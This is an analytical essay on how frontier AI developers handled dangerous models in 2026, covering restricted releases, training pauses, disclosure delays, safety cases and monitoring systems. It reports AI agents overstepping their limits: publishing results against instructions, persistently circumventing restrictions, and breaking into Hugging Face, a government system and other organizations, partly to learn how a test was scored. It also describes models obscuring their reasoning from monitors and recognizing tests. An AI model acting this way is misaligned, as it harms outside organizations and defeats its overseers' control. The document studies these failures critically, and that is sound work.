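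Altman matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators almost at once, the clearest case of a rival matching a specific promise. Amodei wrote that by late November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and that a voluntary White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. Zvi welcomed the access but reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both had trade secrets to protect.

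## Restricted releases and training pauses in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether frontier developers could correct course. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models they considered dangerous, and both discovered that their own AI had broken into outside organizations. They also published new plans, in which public release had a smaller role than in the founding documents.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos Preview

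Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the threat it posed to computer security. In June Amodei wrote that models like it could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

The restricted release fits the claim that moving in steps gives warning, because people learned from one model about a danger that later models could make worse. It doesn't fit the idea that society adapts by using each model in turn, since most people could not use this one.

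Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. That four-month delay is about two and a half times as long as a leader typically stays first on Epoch's index. But Anthropic still had the model and could work on the next one, so the loss was probably more commercial than technical.

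Keeping a model from customers does not make the developer's own tests safer. Starting in April, Claude models broke into real organizations during some of Anthropic's tests.

### OpenAI's new reason for wide access

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, divided the company's history into phases (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). In the second, OpenAI deployed its systems and learned from how people used them. In the third, which they said was just beginning, the task is to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy to use. They still expected society to adapt, and compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only with seat belts, crash tests and driving licences. But their main reason for wide access was now that concentrated power is fragile and that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed".

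The only support given for this claim is a general appeal to history, so it is closer to an assertion than an argument. Public access to a chatbot also gives people no say over what OpenAI trains next, and the company can withdraw that access. The comparison with cars works best for harms that occur one at a time, as crashes do, because society then has time to develop safeguards such as seat belts.

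Altman and Pachocki also wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed". It would provide an institution for the coordination Altman had hoped for in 2023, but they still didn't specify what would trigger a slowdown.

### Iterative deployment moves indoors

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is OpenAI's best case for learning from use. It describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

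In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the model also published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cite the method. One of them came from Claude Opus 4.7, which had picked it up during testing by another company.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can be harmful even when each looks acceptable. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access and concluded that the experience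 "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in March 2025, when it gave no example of a threat it had discovered only through use. But the evidence supports only giving a new model to a few employees before giving it to many. In 2023 iterative deployment was also meant to let the public and its institutions adapt, which they can't do if they have never seen the model.

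OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since it restored access to one model under new safeguards. The same day, it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. The statements don't strictly conflict, because the first covered only that model and the attack came from a cybersecurity test, but they show that OpenAI had applied the lesson narrowly.

### When the danger begins before release

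A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or test in which models could use tools. A company can still learn something from releasing such a model to the public, but only after the model has been through internal development and testing that were already dangerous.

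On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept the idea of gradual release but made it conditional on safeguards against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It noted that the model could also take unauthorized actions during development.

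OpenAI's evidence came from its own tests, in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps, based on the Hugging Face incident, that tempted a model to attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. That would be a large improvement, but a model that recognized the trap would also score zero, and Anthropic has found that its models often recognize tests.

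Five days later OpenAI published "Research acceleration", on how much of its research AI now does. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that AI agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday by a human researcher. Kahn called this research output, but OpenAI's figure measures effort. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI said people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned.

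OpenAI learns about agents when its employees use them. But that use also helps build the next model, which leaves less time to apply what OpenAI learns. Public release also shortens that time, but less directly.

### "An Alien Mind"

On the same day, Pachocki (2026) published a more worried essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and he expected the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023. Jumps over several years can be compatible with OpenAI's 2025 claim that progress is continuous. But OpenAI had treated continuity as a reason for confidence in learning from each system, whereas Pachocki, expecting these jumps, called for "extreme caution".

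One of Pachocki's reasons concerns course correction. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act. He reported that this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Problems therefore become harder to notice as the models become more dangerous. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress.

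In his case for continuing, he hardly relies on users' experience with released models. The strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn thought this was circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. But it is not entirely circular, because a defender who gets a model a month before attackers do can use that month to repair weak systems. This requires giving the model to defenders first, and they have to finish the repairs in time, so the argument supports a restricted release better than a general one. It could also keep every developer training smarter models, if each treats the others' models as its reason to hurry.

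Pachocki rejected racing at all costs. He wanted developers to build up safety cases for more capable models, and auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce minimum standards for continuing development. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed. The statement is notable coming from OpenAI's chief scientist because Anthropic, a rival, had withdrawn its promise to pause alone seven months earlier.

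### How long it took to find out

In the July attack, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test helped break into Hugging Face, according to METR's August investigation. METR thought the break-in was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents also reached four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named them. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed break-ins at three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the Australian case as the hacking of a government website.

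| Incident | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organizations during tests, starting in April | By 30 July | 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the earliest case | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agents gained access to Australia's Medicare system on 18 June | August, 44 to 74 days later | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access | Notification came 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of the access |
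| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July | 20 July, 7 days after the attack ended | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, 3 days after it ended | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August |
| An OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | The same day, by OpenAI's account | By 25 September, at most 5 days later | OpenAI stopped the run and paused frontier training until 1 October |

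Hugging Face knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. According to Kahn, OpenAI's agents also took over a page on a German wiki, and the company had not disclosed this when evidence emerged in early September. The people responsible for the system in Australia waited almost three months to hear from OpenAI.

The September incident went much better. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reported that OpenAI's own monitor caught it, and the company stopped the run. But this was an easier problem than a swarm attacking other companies for three days, because OpenAI was watching the training run closely and the model gained only limited access. The incident suggests that detection had improved, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would handle a harder case.

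Many other incidents may belong in the table. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those allegations yet, and the incidents probably vary widely in seriousness, but a monitor that caught 95 percent of 80 incidents would still miss four.

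### What the pauses covered

The pauses differed in what they stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Separately, for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. It put its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training and testing.

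OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, 39 days after it had traced the attack. If the whole company had stopped work for those 39 days, it would have missed about 1.7 points of progress on Epoch's index at the recent rate. The actual loss of research progress was probably smaller, but the new safeguards also require ongoing computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to what the monitored work uses.

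Anthropic described its own pauses on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On 9 September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a limited release between its two training pauses. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it released the model 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organizations in an access programme called Daybreak got the model first, and that paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI had spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months. A few days is long enough to catch a serious fault that appears immediately, but not to learn how people will misuse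 a model.

OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and planned to give more defenders access later. It warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as otherwise the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Most customers could therefore get used to its general abilities while only a few people had access to its most dangerous ones. The 2023 case for gradual release did not cover this compromise.

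After the September incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model and praised it for staying within its authorized scope. If its successor was worse at this, the lessons from one model had not fully carried over to the next, even within the same family. But the tests worked, and OpenAI acted on the result before any customer had the model.

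### What had changed by December

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. Its models now train on an "offline world" of stored web pages, without access to the live internet, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI had already built this offline world before the September incident, so cutting off the internet was not enough on its own. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways for supposedly separate agents to communicate, but no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

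METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also reported finding several new weaknesses in October. It is good news that someone found each flaw before a model in training used it, but together the discoveries suggest that OpenAI had been training its models in systems less secure than it thought. The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that it hadn't described those safeguards.

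In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider. A new system, Control Room, can stop a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it is working again.

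Requiring a safety case is a larger change than any of the pauses. Unlike Altman's 2023 promise to change plans, it means someone must justify the work before it starts, even if the model may never be released to the public. How much this restrains the company depends on who approves the safety cases and whether they ever reject one.

Control Room also makes it possible to estimate how fast OpenAI can now respond. In August, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. Adding 35 seconds to carry out the stop brings the total to about 61 minutes, compared with seven days between the end of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery. But the long-running model had needed only about an hour to get around its restrictions. The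 monitor can now order a stop itself, which could cut the response to seconds. These figures apply only to activity that the monitor flags.

OpenAI has given outsiders more access by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will study its models, training and monitoring. METR's work will include OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The company acknowledged that this work also supports its commitments under the White House accord of September, so what it learned from the incidents was not its only reason for the agreements.

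On 2 December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying models to Grok Build, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, and said it would make Astra available to more developers and businesses, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). In August it had planned to end the arrangement because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. The new agreement includes stronger protections covering use of the models and their outputs.

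### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment before it trained the next generation, and no incident had prompted the delay. Altman and Anthropic had both said careful developers would do this, and it is the clearest case in 2026 of a company slowing down before something went wrong with the model in question.

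Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It is also trialing a 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one. During the wait, researchers can study the new model and use it for safety research.

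A writer at Tech Trenches was sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The writer accepted that Anthropic had probably delayed something, because it had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could resolve many of these doubts if Anthropic showed them the schedule and let them publish their findings.

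OpenAI answered within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such a limit would conflict with the idea that developers can safely keep going if each step is small enough.

### Did developers correct course?

One can read 2026 as a success for the developers' approach. They noticed problems, stopped valuable work, changed how they operated and carried on. OpenAI went beyond Altman's 2023 promise, which covered deployment but not training. Twice in three months, it paused its best models while its rivals continued, which sceptics had good reason to doubt a company would do.

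How the companies found out does not fit this reading well, and neither does the warning before the attack. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public, and it learned of the Australian access at least six weeks late. It had also seen a model persistently trying to get around its restrictions, and had paused and fixed that model weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Gradual release is supposed to provide mild early signs like this one. But OpenAI did not extend the monitoring to all its other tests in time, and applying the lesson across the company would have helped more than further warning.

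On a less favourable reading, public release had little to do with either the harm or its remedy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, and OpenAI concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Releasing models to the public gradually would not make such a test safer. The two best-documented discoveries came from a victim and from OpenAI's own monitor, not from people using a released model.

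But this reading doesn't explain where the safeguards came from. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. Releasing models gave it a reason to build these protections and let it design them against actual attackers. However, it failed to use equally strong protections for its own tests. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI would presumably have tested them anyway.

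Outsiders sometimes noticed problems first, which counts against relying on developers to detect their own failures. It is also a reason to let more people examine the models, which is part of the case for release. Embedded evaluators are another way to do this. They can examine a model during training, when customers can't, although four organizations will not try as many things as millions of users do.
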